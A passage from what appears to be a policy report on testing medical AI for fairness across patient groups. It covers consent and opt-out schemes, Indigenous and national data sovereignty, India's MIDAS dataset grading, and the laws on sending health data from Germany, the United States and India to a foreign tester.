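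These surveys covered research or AI in general, not checking a finished model for bias, which patients might view more favorably. Brazer, Tessier-Sherman and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Community Comfort With Automatic Sharing of Race, Ethnicity, and Language Data*, which studied how comfortable 1,196 adults in Connecticut were with health care providers passing on these data. Fairness tests depend on such labels, but the question was about health care, not AI.

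Answers from rich countries may not apply in poorer ones. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health professionals, who said their trust in medical AI depended partly on local validation. The interviewees also raised worries about confidentiality and bias. Their views are useful, but they cannot show what Jordanian patients would accept.

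### England since care.data

In 2013 NHS England, which runs England's health service, announced care.data, a national database that would link GP and hospital records for research and planning. It would include patients unless they objected. Households were sent a leaflet in early 2014, but many people did not remember receiving it, and critics feared that insurers and other companies would get access to the data. NHS England postponed the scheme within weeks, and the government closed it in 2016.

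*The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* reports that at the end of 2017, after the scheme had ended, the NHS still had 1.8 million requests to keep GP records inside the practice and 1.4 million to stop the national data body from passing on identifiable information. Some patients had made both. In 2018, a single national opt-out from research and planning replaced the second kind of request.

In May 2021 the government tried again, with a central database of pseudonymised GP records, and campaigners urged people to opt out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1.34 million new opt-outs in the month to the end of June, raising the rate from 2.77% to 4.97% of registered patients. The government postponed the scheme, but the people who had opted out did not opt back in, and the rate was 5.4% in January 2024 and 5.6% in July 2025.

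Researchers at two London universities trained Foresight, an AI model that predicts patients' future health, on de-identified records of about 57 million people inside NHS England's secure environment. The GP records came from a collection meant for COVID-19 research. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports that a joint committee of the doctors' union and the Royal College of GPs objected that nobody had told it about the new use. NHS England paused the project in 2025. According to ZME Science, the researchers left out people who had refused to share their GP records, but the refusals did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries.

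The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the data protection regulator that NHS England treats pseudonymised records as not personal and so denies patients data rights over them. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group asks researchers to leave out everyone who has refused and to show patients in the NHS App how projects use their data. The Foresight dispute illustrates the consent argument well because it was not about records leaving England or anyone identifying a patient.

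Mistrust of one project can also reduce the data available to others. The Federated Data Platform, which connects NHS records for planning and running services, uses software from the American company Palantir. In July 2026 NHS England admitted that its paperwork had not disclosed that Palantir staff can see identifiable patient data (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*). A minister, James Frith, told MPs that about 60,000 more people had opted out over four months and that he was worried about mistrust of Palantir (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). That is only about 0.1% of the population, but those people's records are now missing from medical research unrelated to Palantir. The National Data Guardian, the government's adviser on patient data, has since urged ministers to give public trust substantial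 weight when they choose suppliers (*NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026).

English patients who opt out can't easily tell which projects will respect their choice. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, a dataset of eye patients in London, excludes everyone who has opted out, about 7% of people in the area. The national statistics office's research service applies opt-outs to GP data but not to most other NHS data, according to medConfidential, and London's secure environment does not disclose its policy. American patients can find it hard to opt out at all. *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (Rosenblat, 2026) describes an attempt that involved a notary and hospital staff who gave wrong information.

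### Harm to people who never took part

Individual consent also can't protect other members of a donor's group, however the form is worded. Starting in 1990, members of the Havasupai, a small Native American people in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The university settled the resulting dispute in 2010. A finding about inbreeding among the Havasupai reflects on all of them, including those who never gave blood.

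Bak, Madai and colleagues make the same point about AI in *You Can't Have AI Both Ways* (2022). A model trained on consenting patients' data yields rules that can be applied to people who refused. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because a pattern across a whole community barely depends on any one person's record.

A fairness test can do this kind of harm too. Suppose an audit reports that tuberculosis software raises many false alarms in one migrant community, and mentions that the disease is common there. Landlords and employers may remember only that the disease is common. Leaving the community out of the audit would protect its members from that stigma, but the software would keep making the same errors about them. The tester can reduce the harm by asking members of the community how to word the result, or by sending the details to the manufacturer and the clinics before publishing.

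### When asking for consent skews the data

Requiring consent can defeat the purpose of a fairness test, because the patients who are less likely to sign a form are often the ones the test most needs to include. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, measured this in Geneva, where the hospitals mailed their consent form to 44,819 recent inpatients. 23% signed, 6% refused, and nearly two-thirds never answered. Leaving aside refusals and undelivered letters, 32% of Swiss patients signed, compared with 20% of foreigners; the rate was 29% among French speakers and 15% among people whose language had no translation of the form. People with dementia or a drug problem were also less likely to sign.

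The clearest evidence that the consent procedure itself causes this comes from a randomised comparison in South Australia, one of 15 studies reviewed in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023). Researchers wrote to 1,129 mothers for permission to link their babies' vaccination and hospital records. Half had to reply to agree (opt-in), and half had to reply to refuse (opt-out). The participation rate was 21% with opt-in and 96% with opt-out. In the opt-in group, mothers with a degree were about three times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16. Education and income made no significant difference in the opt-out group. Since only 4% refused when refusing took a reply, most of the opt-in mothers who didn't reply probably had no objection.

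Low consent rates make a fairness test less precise. Detecting a 5-point drop in sensitivity takes 683 patients with the disease in each subgroup. At the Geneva rates, reaching that number means writing to about 2,350 French-speaking patients, but more than 4,400 patients whose language had no translation. At the Australian opt-out rate, it would take about 710 patients from either group.

The second problem is bias, if the people who consent are easier or harder to diagnose than those who don't. In a New Zealand breast cancer register, cancer had spread in 13% of the women without recorded consent, some of whom may never have been asked, compared with 3% of those who consented. Suppose a model detects 95% of advanced cancers and 75% of early ones, and half the cases in each of two ethnic groups are advanced. Its sensitivity is 85% in both groups. If patients with advanced disease in the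 second group consent half as often as everyone else, only a third of that group's cases in the test will be advanced. The group's measured sensitivity will fall to about 82%, and the audit will wrongly show a gap of about 3 points between the groups.

Researchers disagree about whether statistics can correct consent bias. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* reports that Rothstein and Shoben think people overestimate the bias and that statistical techniques can correct it, though others have questioned this. A Dutch trial, *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures*, concludes that correction is impossible because the bias runs in different directions in different studies. But a varying direction doesn't rule out correction. In the example above, counting each advanced case in the second group twice brings the sensitivity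 back to 85%, and a similar correction would work if the bias ran the other way. This weighting requires the researcher to know how many of the patients who didn't consent had advanced disease, however, and it cannot fix differences that nobody recorded. The Geneva team could not look at the records of patients who had refused, even to compare them with the rest.

Better ways of asking for consent would remove some of the bias. In the studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, opt-in requests by post got 57% agreement on average, and requests at registration or intake got 90%. One British stroke service that asked patients during their care got agreement from 1,050 of 1,061. But seeking consent is expensive. *Ethical issues in implementation research* reports that a Canadian disease register spent a quarter of its budget on it and still enrolled only 50.6% of patients. Few clinics in poorer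 countries could spare the staff.

Consent bias is therefore a good argument against relying on mailed opt-in forms, but a much weaker one against letting patients refuse. Tazare and colleagues calculated that if 5% of people opted out at random, a study with 80% statistical power would still have 78%. But opt-outs are not random. In June 2021 they ranged from 2.3% of patients in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, and an earlier analysis found higher rates among Black people than among white or Asian people. The national rate may also be low because many patients don't know they can opt out. After publicity in 2021 made more of them aware, the rate almost doubled in a month. An opt-out scheme that informed patients as fully as the moral argument for consent requires might lose much more data.

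### Presumed consent and community boards

Bosmani and colleagues suggest replacing signed forms with an opt-out, along with regular information for patients and strict ethics oversight. A fairness audit could use a narrower opt-out. A hospital would tell its patients that it checks its software for unequal errors, run the test on its own computers with the records of everyone who had not objected, and release only the counts. This is close to a hospital checking the quality of its own work, and no records would go to the foreign universities and companies that many Germans rejected as recipients. The permission would not cover copying records abroad or training a new product. The hospital could also publish how many people in each subgroup had objected, so readers could judge how much their absence might have changed the result.

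Some patients would probably accept researchers using their records without asking first. In British focus groups described in *Let's get the best quality research we can*, people split evenly over whether this should be allowed. After hearing how consent can skew a study, one participant argued for not asking at all. But a few focus groups cannot represent opinion across Britain, let alone in other countries.

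Community boards address the harm to groups. A board of patients and local residents can ask whether a study might stigmatise a neighbourhood, which individual consent does not settle. Bak and colleagues recommend a fair public process for decisions about health data, based on the work of the philosopher Norman Daniels. In practice, that would mean a board that publishes its reasons and hears appeals. Its members would still need some claim to speak for the people in the records, and that claim would be weak if the hospital that wants the data chose them. The board would also have to decide before any data went abroad, because a foreign recipient would not have to follow a later decision unless a contract or law required it.

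## The case for data sovereignty

Suppose every patient at a hospital in Kampala agreed to let a foreign university use their X-rays, and a community board approved. That would settle consent, but somebody would still have to decide who uses the X-rays next, whose names go on the papers, and what the hospital pays for any resulting software. If the university has the data, the money and the engineers, it will mostly decide these things itself.

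Advocates of data sovereignty see this imbalance as the main problem. Rana, Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, argue that efforts to supply poorer countries with data treat "an issue of unequal power" as a simple shortage. They also want much more data from those countries, but they think a country that only hands over records lets others decide how to test, certify and pay for medical AI. The paper holds up an Indian data scheme as a model, and two of the paper's five authors are among that scheme's principal investigators, according to MIDAS's *Building India's Health AI Infrastructure*.

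### Sovereignty, localisation and access

Data sovereignty is the authority of a country, community or institution to decide who collects data about its people, who may use it and who benefits. Rana and colleagues would give this authority to the institutions closest to the patients, from data collection through to the testing of models and the sharing of benefits. They distinguish sovereignty from data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country, and from access, which is permission to use data without a say in how it is governed.

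A country can easily have localisation or access without sovereignty, and it can share a good deal of data abroad without giving sovereignty up. If a law kept all Ugandan X-rays on servers in Kampala, but an American company ran the servers and chose who could use them, Uganda would have localisation without sovereignty. Ugandan researchers who download the MIMIC records from Boston have access, but no say over what the hospital collects or releases. A Ugandan hospital that sends X-rays to a tester in Geneva still exercises sovereignty if it wrote the terms and can refuse the next request.

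### Indigenous data governance

Much of the thinking about collective authority over data comes from Indigenous peoples. In 1998, a committee overseeing a health survey of First Nations and Inuit in Canada drew up the principles known as OCAP: ownership, control, access and possession. *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, from the First Nations Information Governance Centre, explains that a community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns personal information. The community may control research from planning to the management of the results, and it must be able to see data about itself wherever that data is held. Possession, which the committee added shortly after the other three, means physically holding the data. The Centre calls it the mechanism for asserting and protecting ownership.

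The First Nations Information Governance Centre says that no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information, and that this is largely why the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) exist. Privacy law protects individuals but does little about findings that harm a whole community.

The Centre names the misuse of blood from the Havasupai in Arizona and the Nuu-chah-nulth in British Columbia among the abuses that motivated OCAP. The dates don't quite fit, because OCAP dates from 1998 and neither people learned of the misuse until later. Still, both cases show what the principles were meant to prevent, and both were well known by the time Indigenous groups wrote international principles.

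The Havasupai case, usually told as a failure of individual consent, also concerned the tribe's authority. According to Kabata (2024), in *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, the tribal council authorised a study of diabetes in 1990, but the consent form used the phrase "behavioral/medical disorders", which could cover almost anything. One donor, Carletta Tilousi, learned of the research unrelated to diabetes at a dissertation presentation in 2003, as *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* recounts (AI/AN stands for American Indian and Alaska Native). An investigation then traced 23 publications to the samples, only eight of them about diabetes.

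Donors and the tribe filed separate lawsuits. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a settlement that included an apology, the return of the samples and compensation for 41 people. Kabata puts the payment at $700,000, or about $17,000 each. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether a tribe has rights in its members' samples beyond the members' own.

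In 1985 a researcher at the University of British Columbia collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth to look for a genetic cause of arthritis. He took the samples to Utah in 1986 and to Oxford in 1996, where other researchers used them for work on viruses and on population genetics. The Nuu-chah-nulth had signed consent forms only for the arthritis study. They found out about the other research in 2000 and protested to the university, which got the samples back in 2004. The Nuu-chah-nulth then set up their own research ethics committee.

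International principles followed from a 2018 workshop in Botswana. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets them out as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. CARE draws on OCAP and is meant to complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all the FAIR principles without benefiting the people it describes. Carroll and colleagues note that non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most data about Indigenous peoples, so under CARE, Indigenous peoples should have a say over data held elsewhere as well as control of new collections.

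### The charge of data colonialism

Critics apply the same reasoning to whole countries, and compare health data to the raw materials that colonies once exported. In their account, samples and records leave a poor country, researchers in a rich one turn them into papers, patents and products, and the poor country then buys the products if it can afford them. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* (van Kessel, Carter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term digital colonialism for extracting data from poorer places while imposing technology on them. It warns that poor countries can become testing grounds for tools meant for wealthier ones. African critics have made similar complaints about the health agreements that the United States negotiated in 2025 and 2026.

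The comparison with raw materials is imperfect, because a hospital that sends a copy of its X-rays abroad still has the originals. But it may lose the chance to use them first, and it may lose bargaining power, since a company that already has a copy has little reason to offer free software in return for one.

The case for data sovereignty is harder to make because medical AI uses so little data from poor countries. Public collections of abdominal scans include none from sub-Saharan Africa, so it is hard to argue that rich countries built them by taking scans from Africa. Kabata describes exploitation and under-representation as competing accounts of genetic research on Indigenous peoples. But exploitation can contribute to under-representation, since people who feel exploited stop taking part.

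The Human Genome Diversity Project was meant to make genetics more representative by studying 400 to 500 isolated and culturally distinct groups. Its organisers had much the same motive as researchers who now want more varied data for medical AI, but Indigenous groups around the world issued at least 30 declarations denouncing the project.

### What people in poorer countries ask for

*What constitutes equitable data sharing in global health research?* (Evertsz, Bull and Pratt, 2023) is the fullest summary of what people in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) consider fair. It reviews 26 articles published from 2015 to September 2020: ten interview studies or similar qualitative research, one survey, six case studies, and nine commentaries or conceptual papers. The people quoted included researchers, fieldworkers, study participants, community representatives and members of ethics committees.

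Their most common worry was that researchers in rich countries would take data without sharing the benefits. Many LMIC researchers have no time or money to analyse data again after collecting it, so a rule that everyone must share mainly helps people who do. Most of those quoted wanted authorship, or academic credit of equal value, when others publish from their data, and thought a line in the acknowledgements was too little. They also asked for:

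- a period in which the original team can publish first, and control over who gets the data after that
- help with the cost of preparing and maintaining datasets
- training and funding, so that local researchers can do the later analyses themselves
- research that serves the places the data came from, with results returned to communities and health ministries
- access for those communities to any commercial products, such as vaccines

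Some wanted open data, but many thought the likely harm to researchers and participants outweighed the benefit. Some preferred to treat the holder of data as a custodian with duties to patients and the wider public, while others wanted ownership rights that would let them claim credit and refuse access. Some community representatives were happy for the benefits to go to the public at large because they saw publicly funded health data as a public good.

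The review describes the complaints well but is weak evidence of how common they are. Sixteen of the articles came from institutions or projects linked to the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, and 23 had at least one author based in a rich country. Evertsz and colleagues acknowledge that none of them comes from an LMIC, and that views from South America and the Middle East were lacking. Rana and colleagues cite the review as showing that local stewardship speeds up regulatory approval, but it covers opinions and case studies and did not measure approval times.

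Much of what these researchers ask for concerns their careers, which matters because a country needs its own scientists to check what it buys. But authorship for a Ugandan radiologist does not make an AI X-ray reader better at finding tuberculosis in Ugandans. A fair exchange for the data used in a fairness test would also have to benefit patients. For example, the manufacturer could promise to fix any fault the test finds and to supply the corrected version at a price the hospital can afford.

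### India's graded datasets

India's programme, Medical Imaging Datasets for India (MIDAS), tries to put sovereignty into practice by building and grading datasets at home. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), a government agency, runs it with the Indian Institute of Science and a technology centre called ARTPARK. Hospitals collect and label the images. Assessors score each dataset from 0 to 100 on how well it represents patients and on its documentation, technical quality and governance. The score determines which of five grades, from Bronze to Diamond, the dataset receives. Outside auditors check each dataset before release.

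The first dataset to earn a Gold grade came out in October 2024 and contains 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six Indian cancer centres. Anyone may download it for non-commercial use. Rana and colleagues report 738 downloads in its first month on AIKosh, the national AI repository. A second Gold dataset, on growths in the membrane around the brain, followed in March 2025. Both record patients' age, gender and ethnicity, which fairness tests need and many public datasets lack.

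The collection is still small. MIDAS's *Disease Datasets* lists about 3,100 records on mouth diseases across six datasets, 583 on breast diseases, 60 on eye diseases and 57 on brain diseases. The documentation could also be better. AIKosh's *Oral Cancer Imaging and Clinical Dataset* has the brain dataset's description and lists the licence as "NA".

It is also unclear how much a Gold grade meant. In a document for expert reviewers, ICMR (2025) concedes that the programme's early quality assessment was "largely qualitative and expert-led". The draft of a new version (ICMR, 2025) is much more exact, scoring a dataset from 0 to 4 in 15 areas and converting the total to a percentage. Top marks for representativeness require the dataset to be within 0.10 standard deviations of its target on key characteristics. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, for instance, the average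 age must be within 1.5 years of the target.

This formula has a serious weakness on fairness. A dataset could score 0 for representativeness and 4 in each of the other 14 areas, for a total of 56 out of 60, or 93%. That would earn a Platinum grade, which the draft describes as "best-practice". ICMR could fix this by requiring a minimum score for representativeness before any dataset gets a high grade.

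The draft scores privacy separately. An assessor finds the smallest group of patients who share the same age, sex, region and similar details, and divides 100 by the number of patients in that group. The assessor then multiplies the result by 1.5 for sensitive records, such as those on HIV or tuberculosis, or by 2 for the most sensitive class, which includes registries of tribal peoples. The maximum score is 100.

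| Patients in the smallest matching group | Routine data | HIV or tuberculosis records | Tribal registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (low risk) | 15 (low) | 20 (moderate) |
| 4 | 25 (moderate) | 38 (moderate) | 50 (high) |
| 1 | 100 (very high) | 100 (very high) | 100 (very high) |

The labels needed for a fairness test can divide patients into groups so small that one contains a single patient, which puts the whole dataset in the bottom row. The draft would then allow only totals or results protected by differential privacy to be released. Totals are enough to calculate a gap in sensitivity, so the rule would still permit a basic fairness test if somebody in India ran it.

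### A data commons among poorer countries

Rana and colleagues propose that other countries join India in a "South-South Data Commons" ("South" is shorthand for poorer countries). The proposal has three parts.

Members would grade their datasets by a common standard. Without one, each country might invent its own, and a Gold rating could mean something different in India than in Kenya. Indian institutions and the African Health Data Space would maintain the standard together and align it with MAIDA's, the Harvard project that collects scans from hospitals around the world.

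Different institutions would share governance. Hospitals and other local institutions would keep the data and stay responsible for consent and ethics approval. Public research institutes or accredited laboratories would check the datasets and test models on them. National platforms such as AIKosh would publish the audit grades and summaries, so that people elsewhere could see what a dataset contained without receiving it.

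Finally, governments would tie payments for AI products to how well the products performed on the graded datasets. Rana and colleagues take the idea from an NHS award scheme in England. They report that the scheme paid the last instalment only if a product met targets for accuracy and fairness on a national set of COVID-19 chest images. They expect companies to pay for larger and more varied datasets to earn such bonuses. To cover the upkeep, they suggest development loans, charitable grants and a small levy on medical tests that use AI.

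This is the most promising part of the plan, because a buyer can demand a fairness test that a seller would prefer to avoid. But it works poorly with datasets that anyone can download, since a company could train its product on the same images used to determine its payment. Governments would have to keep some images back for testing, as FIND does with its tuberculosis library. They should also be wary of letting companies pay for the data used to judge them.

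### Whose sovereignty?

A government that claims authority over its people's data may use it against some of them, or ignore them. Kabata discusses a study in which researchers sequenced the genome of one San man from Namibia and parts of the genomes of three others. Namibia's health ministry and the ethics boards of three universities gave permission, and the four men consented on video. After the results appeared in 2010, a regional San organisation protested that nobody had asked for its approval. If sovereignty belongs to the state, the researchers acted properly.

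India's draft puts tribal registries in the same class as forensic genetics and data under national security control, which strongly protects them against outsiders. But a national centre calculates the scores, and a committee it appoints endorses the release. The draft gives credit for consulting the people affected but does not require their agreement for release.

Defenders of sovereignty can reply that this is an argument for moving authority closer to the patients. Rana and colleagues give it to local institutions, and hope their approach will help the rural people and ethnic minorities missing from existing datasets. OCAP and CARE go further and give it to the people themselves. That works best where a people has a recognised government, as the Havasupai do. The San live in several countries, and Kabata reports that many African states give Indigenous peoples no political recognition.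 She also cites research that found San people in South Africa making their own decisions without reference to the San Council. A national platform could still require the agreement of a body chosen by a minority's members before releasing data about them, but somebody would first have to help them choose one.

Some communities may not want their health data included at all. Van Kessel's team thinks groups that medical institutions have treated badly may have a right to refuse, though clinics may still use software on them that hasn't been tested on their data.

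### Who may test, and on how many patients

National control can also prevent outsiders from finding faults. A health ministry that has just spent its budget on a product might not want anyone to check whether the product misses disease in women, because such a finding would be embarrassing. The proposed commons relies on third-party evaluators, but if these are public institutes, they may answer to the same ministry. Rana and colleagues point out that outsiders can audit a model without seeing patients' records, as one consortium did with software for diabetic eye disease. This answers the privacy objection to outside audits, but a government can still refuse permission.

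Companies in rich countries can be just as secretive, and much of what buyers know about a product comes from its developer. Still, a government that asks others to trust its control over data could help earn that trust by letting an independent evaluator choose the subgroups and by promising, before anyone has seen the results, to publish them.

The first MIDAS dataset, with 1,000 images, can expose a badly faulty model but is too small to rule out modest gaps between groups. Even if every image showed cancer in a different patient, and half the patients were men and half women, a test with 80% power could detect a drop in sensitivity from 90% only if it fell to about 84% or lower. For an ethnic group that supplied a tenth of the images, the drop would have to be about 12 points. The smallest detectable gaps will be larger in practice, because some lesions in the mouth are not cancer.

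In MIDAS's defence, this was a first release, and the programme is expanding to 13 hospitals. Poorer countries have also built larger collections together. Springer Nature Communities' *Bridging the Data Gap for AI in Oral Cancer Detection* describes MeMoSA-30000, a far bigger set of mouth images that contributors in Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Nepal and elsewhere built over nearly a decade.

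A commons could reach a useful sample size sooner by adding up countries' results. If seven countries each tested a model on 100 men and 100 women with mouth cancer, the combined results would be enough to detect a 5-point gap between the sexes. The countries would have to agree on labels and send four numbers each, but no images would have to move. Comparing one country with another would still take nearly 700 cancers from each.

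## What the law lets cross a border

Suppose a company in France has built software that reads chest X-rays and wants to test its fairness on patients in Germany, the United States, India, Kenya and China. It asks a hospital in each country for X-rays, the true diagnoses, and each patient's age, sex, ethnicity and HIV status. The hospitals would pseudonymise the records and keep the lists that link them to patients' names. The company could instead send its software to the hospitals and ask only for the counts of detected and missed cases in each subgroup.

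The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Patients in | Sending the X-rays to France | Testing at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Usually needs consent or a specific legal permission | Easier, because hospitals may reuse their own records to check quality |
| United States | Needs no consent if the hospital de-identifies the records | Possible, but the law seldom makes it necessary |
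| India | Few limits on export so far, but foreign research needs official approval | Somewhat easier |
| Kenya | Needs the patient's consent and proof of safeguards | Easier, but the company may still have to register |
| China | Needs a filed contract, a certificate or a government assessment | Much easier |

Two sets of rules apply to data from the four countries outside the EU. The hospital follows its own country's law on sending data abroad, and the company follows the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR covers personal data that an organisation based in the EU uses in its work, wherever the patients live, so a Kenyan patient whose X-ray arrives in Lyon also gains rights under European law.

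### Germany and the GDPR

The GDPR forbids member states to restrict the movement of personal data within the EU on privacy grounds, so the border between Germany and France is not itself an obstacle. But Article 9 prohibits the use of health data, genetic data and data that reveals ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent. There are also exceptions for scientific research and the safety of medical devices, but these depend on a further EU or national law with its own safeguards.

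Germany passed such a law, the Health Data Use Act, in 2024. It lets a hospital reuse its patients' records to check the quality of care, improve safety or do medical research without asking the patients again. The hospital generally may not pass the identifiable or coded records to anyone else without consent or another legal permission. A hospital in Munich can therefore run the French software on its own X-rays and publish the fairness gap much more easily than it can send the X-rays to the company.

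The company might argue that coded X-rays are not personal data, since it has no list of names. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) gives this argument some support. In that case, an EU agency that had wound up a Spanish bank passed coded comments from former shareholders and creditors to a consulting firm. The court held that coded data is not necessarily personal for every recipient, and that much depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. But De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of ‘personal data’* explains that the agency still had to tell the shareholders and creditors that the firm would receive their data.

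This helps the company more than the hospital. A file that is anonymous to the company in Lyon can still be personal data for the hospital in Munich, which keeps the list of names, so the hospital still needs a legal basis for sending it. Each label the company requests also weakens its argument, because it makes patients easier to identify.

European regulators have started to turn the ruling into practical advice. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, adopted draft guidelines under which the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the final version will replace a 2014 opinion. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

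The GDPR itself may also change. The European Commission has proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, and the part on AI has already passed separately. On privacy, a September draft by national governments would have made coded data non-personal for an organisation unable to identify the people in it (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). In October the governments agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). This is only their negotiating position with the European Parliament, so a hospital still has to work with the present text and the court's ruling.

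If an American or Indian developer asked for the German records, the hospital would also have to follow the GDPR's rules on sending personal data outside the EU. The GDPR allows a transfer if the European Commission has recognised the destination's data protection as adequate. The Commission has done so for Japan, for example, but for the United States only where the recipient has joined the Data Privacy Framework. Otherwise the hospital would normally use the Commission's standard contract and check that the law in the recipient's country does not undermine it. Explicit consent can also justify a transfer, though regulators intend this for occasional cases. Regulators count remote access as a transfer, so the rules still apply if the records stay on a German server but an engineer in Boston can view them.

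### The European Health Data Space

From 2029, the French company should have another way to test its software on German patients. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for approved purposes, which explicitly include testing algorithms in medical devices. The company would apply for a permit to a national health data access body, which normally has three months to decide. It would then analyse the records in a secure research environment and could take away only anonymous results. If it needed only statistics, it could ask the access body for those instead.

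Patients will be able to opt out, and the regulation bans uses such as advertising and setting insurance premiums. The rules on reuse apply to most data from 26 March 2029, and to genetic data and some other categories from March 2031. Until then, the company has to rely on the GDPR and German law.

Countries that share a permit system may still make different decisions. Grech and Pace (2026) point out in *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* that the GDPR lets each country add its own conditions for health and genetic data. Two access bodies with different views of those conditions could therefore grant different access to identical data. The French company might get its permit in Germany but wait much longer for one in another country, or not get one at all. Grech and Pace also warn that many data holders and access bodies still lack the staff and skills the system needs.

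The regulation provides for permits for users outside the EU, but any transfer of personal data to them must still meet the GDPR's rules and any conditions the member state adds. Even anonymous data can face extra limits if it covers so few patients that someone might one day identify them, which could affect the small subgroups that a fairness test needs to examine. From March 2035, countries outside the EU can apply to join the network if they give European users access to their own data on equivalent terms. A country like Switzerland can do this much more easily than Uganda, where few clinics have electronic records.

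### The United States

American law is the least restrictive of the five for the French company. The privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but they do not cover de-identified data and contain no general ban on sending records abroad. A hospital can de-identify records in two ways.

Under "expert determination", someone with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk that the recipient could identify a patient is very small, and documents the analysis. The expert must consider what other information the recipient could reasonably get. Under "safe harbor", the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, exact dates, ages over 89 and most places smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify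 someone.

Sex, ethnicity, HIV status and ages up to 89 are not among the 18 identifiers, so a safe harbor file can contain nearly everything a fairness test needs. But the checklist doesn't measure the risk that someone could be identified. A file could pass it while describing a 34-year-old Native American man with HIV in Vermont, where very few people fit that description. An expert would probably remove one of these details or make it less precise. The French company would also have to decide whether such a file is anonymous under the GDPR, which an American hospital's certificate doesn't settle.

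Since April 2025, a Justice Department national security rule has also restricted access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The restrictions apply to six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and to people and companies linked to them. The threshold for a large amount depends on the kind of data and applies to the total over 12 months.

| Kind of data | Number of Americans above which the rule applies |
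|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 |
| Health records | 10,000 |
| Basic personal identifiers | 100,000 |

The Justice Department's rule covers data even if it has been anonymised, coded, de-identified or encrypted, whereas HIPAA stops applying once a record no longer identifies anyone. The department is concerned that a foreign government could re-identify people or learn something useful about Americans as a population.

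The rule does not stop a French company from receiving the X-rays, unless investors from a country of concern, such as China, own at least half of it. But if the company buys or licenses more than 10,000 people's records, the contract must forbid it from reselling them to a country of concern or giving one access to them, and the American supplier must report violations. Unpaid exchanges between academics generally fall outside the rule because they are not commercial transactions. The rule also exempts federally funded research and some data that regulators need to approve a medical product.

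A fairness test's design determines whether it reaches the 10,000-person threshold. Detecting a 5-point gap in sensitivity between two subgroups takes about 1,366 patients with the disease, plus some healthy people. A researcher who selects patients whose diagnosis is known can stay well below the threshold, but a test on everyone in a screening programme where 2% have tuberculosis would need about 68,000 people. If the hospital ran that test and released only the counts, the rule would presumably not apply, because a table of counts doesn't describe any individual's health.

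### India

India's Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but the government published the rules needed to apply it only in November 2025. Under the rules, the data protection board came first, and most duties for hospitals and companies begin in May 2027.

India's data protection Act will allow personal data to leave the country unless the government bars transfers to a particular destination. The 2025 rules name no barred destinations. They let the government set conditions on making exported data available to foreign states. The government can also designate the largest data users and require them to keep specified kinds of data in India. It can therefore restrict exports without a new Act, even though the default will be to allow them.

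The Act has no special category for health data. Hospitals will normally need consent, but the Act exempts research and statistics if nobody uses the data to make decisions about the individual it describes and the researcher meets the standards in the rules. A fairness test seems to qualify, because it does not change the care of anyone whose old X-ray it uses. A company testing its own product is less certain to count as a researcher, and the Act does not define the word.

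Until the new duties begin, rules from 2011 apply to companies that hold sensitive data, including medical records. These rules allow transfers abroad if the recipient gives the same level of protection and either the patient has consented or the transfer is necessary for a contract with the patient. Research with foreign partners also normally needs approval from an ethics committee and from a screening committee of the health ministry. A test inside an Indian hospital would need much of the same approval if a foreign company took part, so testing there saves less trouble than it would in China or Germany. The company could also start with the public images from the MIDAS programme, if testing its product did not break the licence's ban on commercial use.

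### Kenya and the Rology judgment

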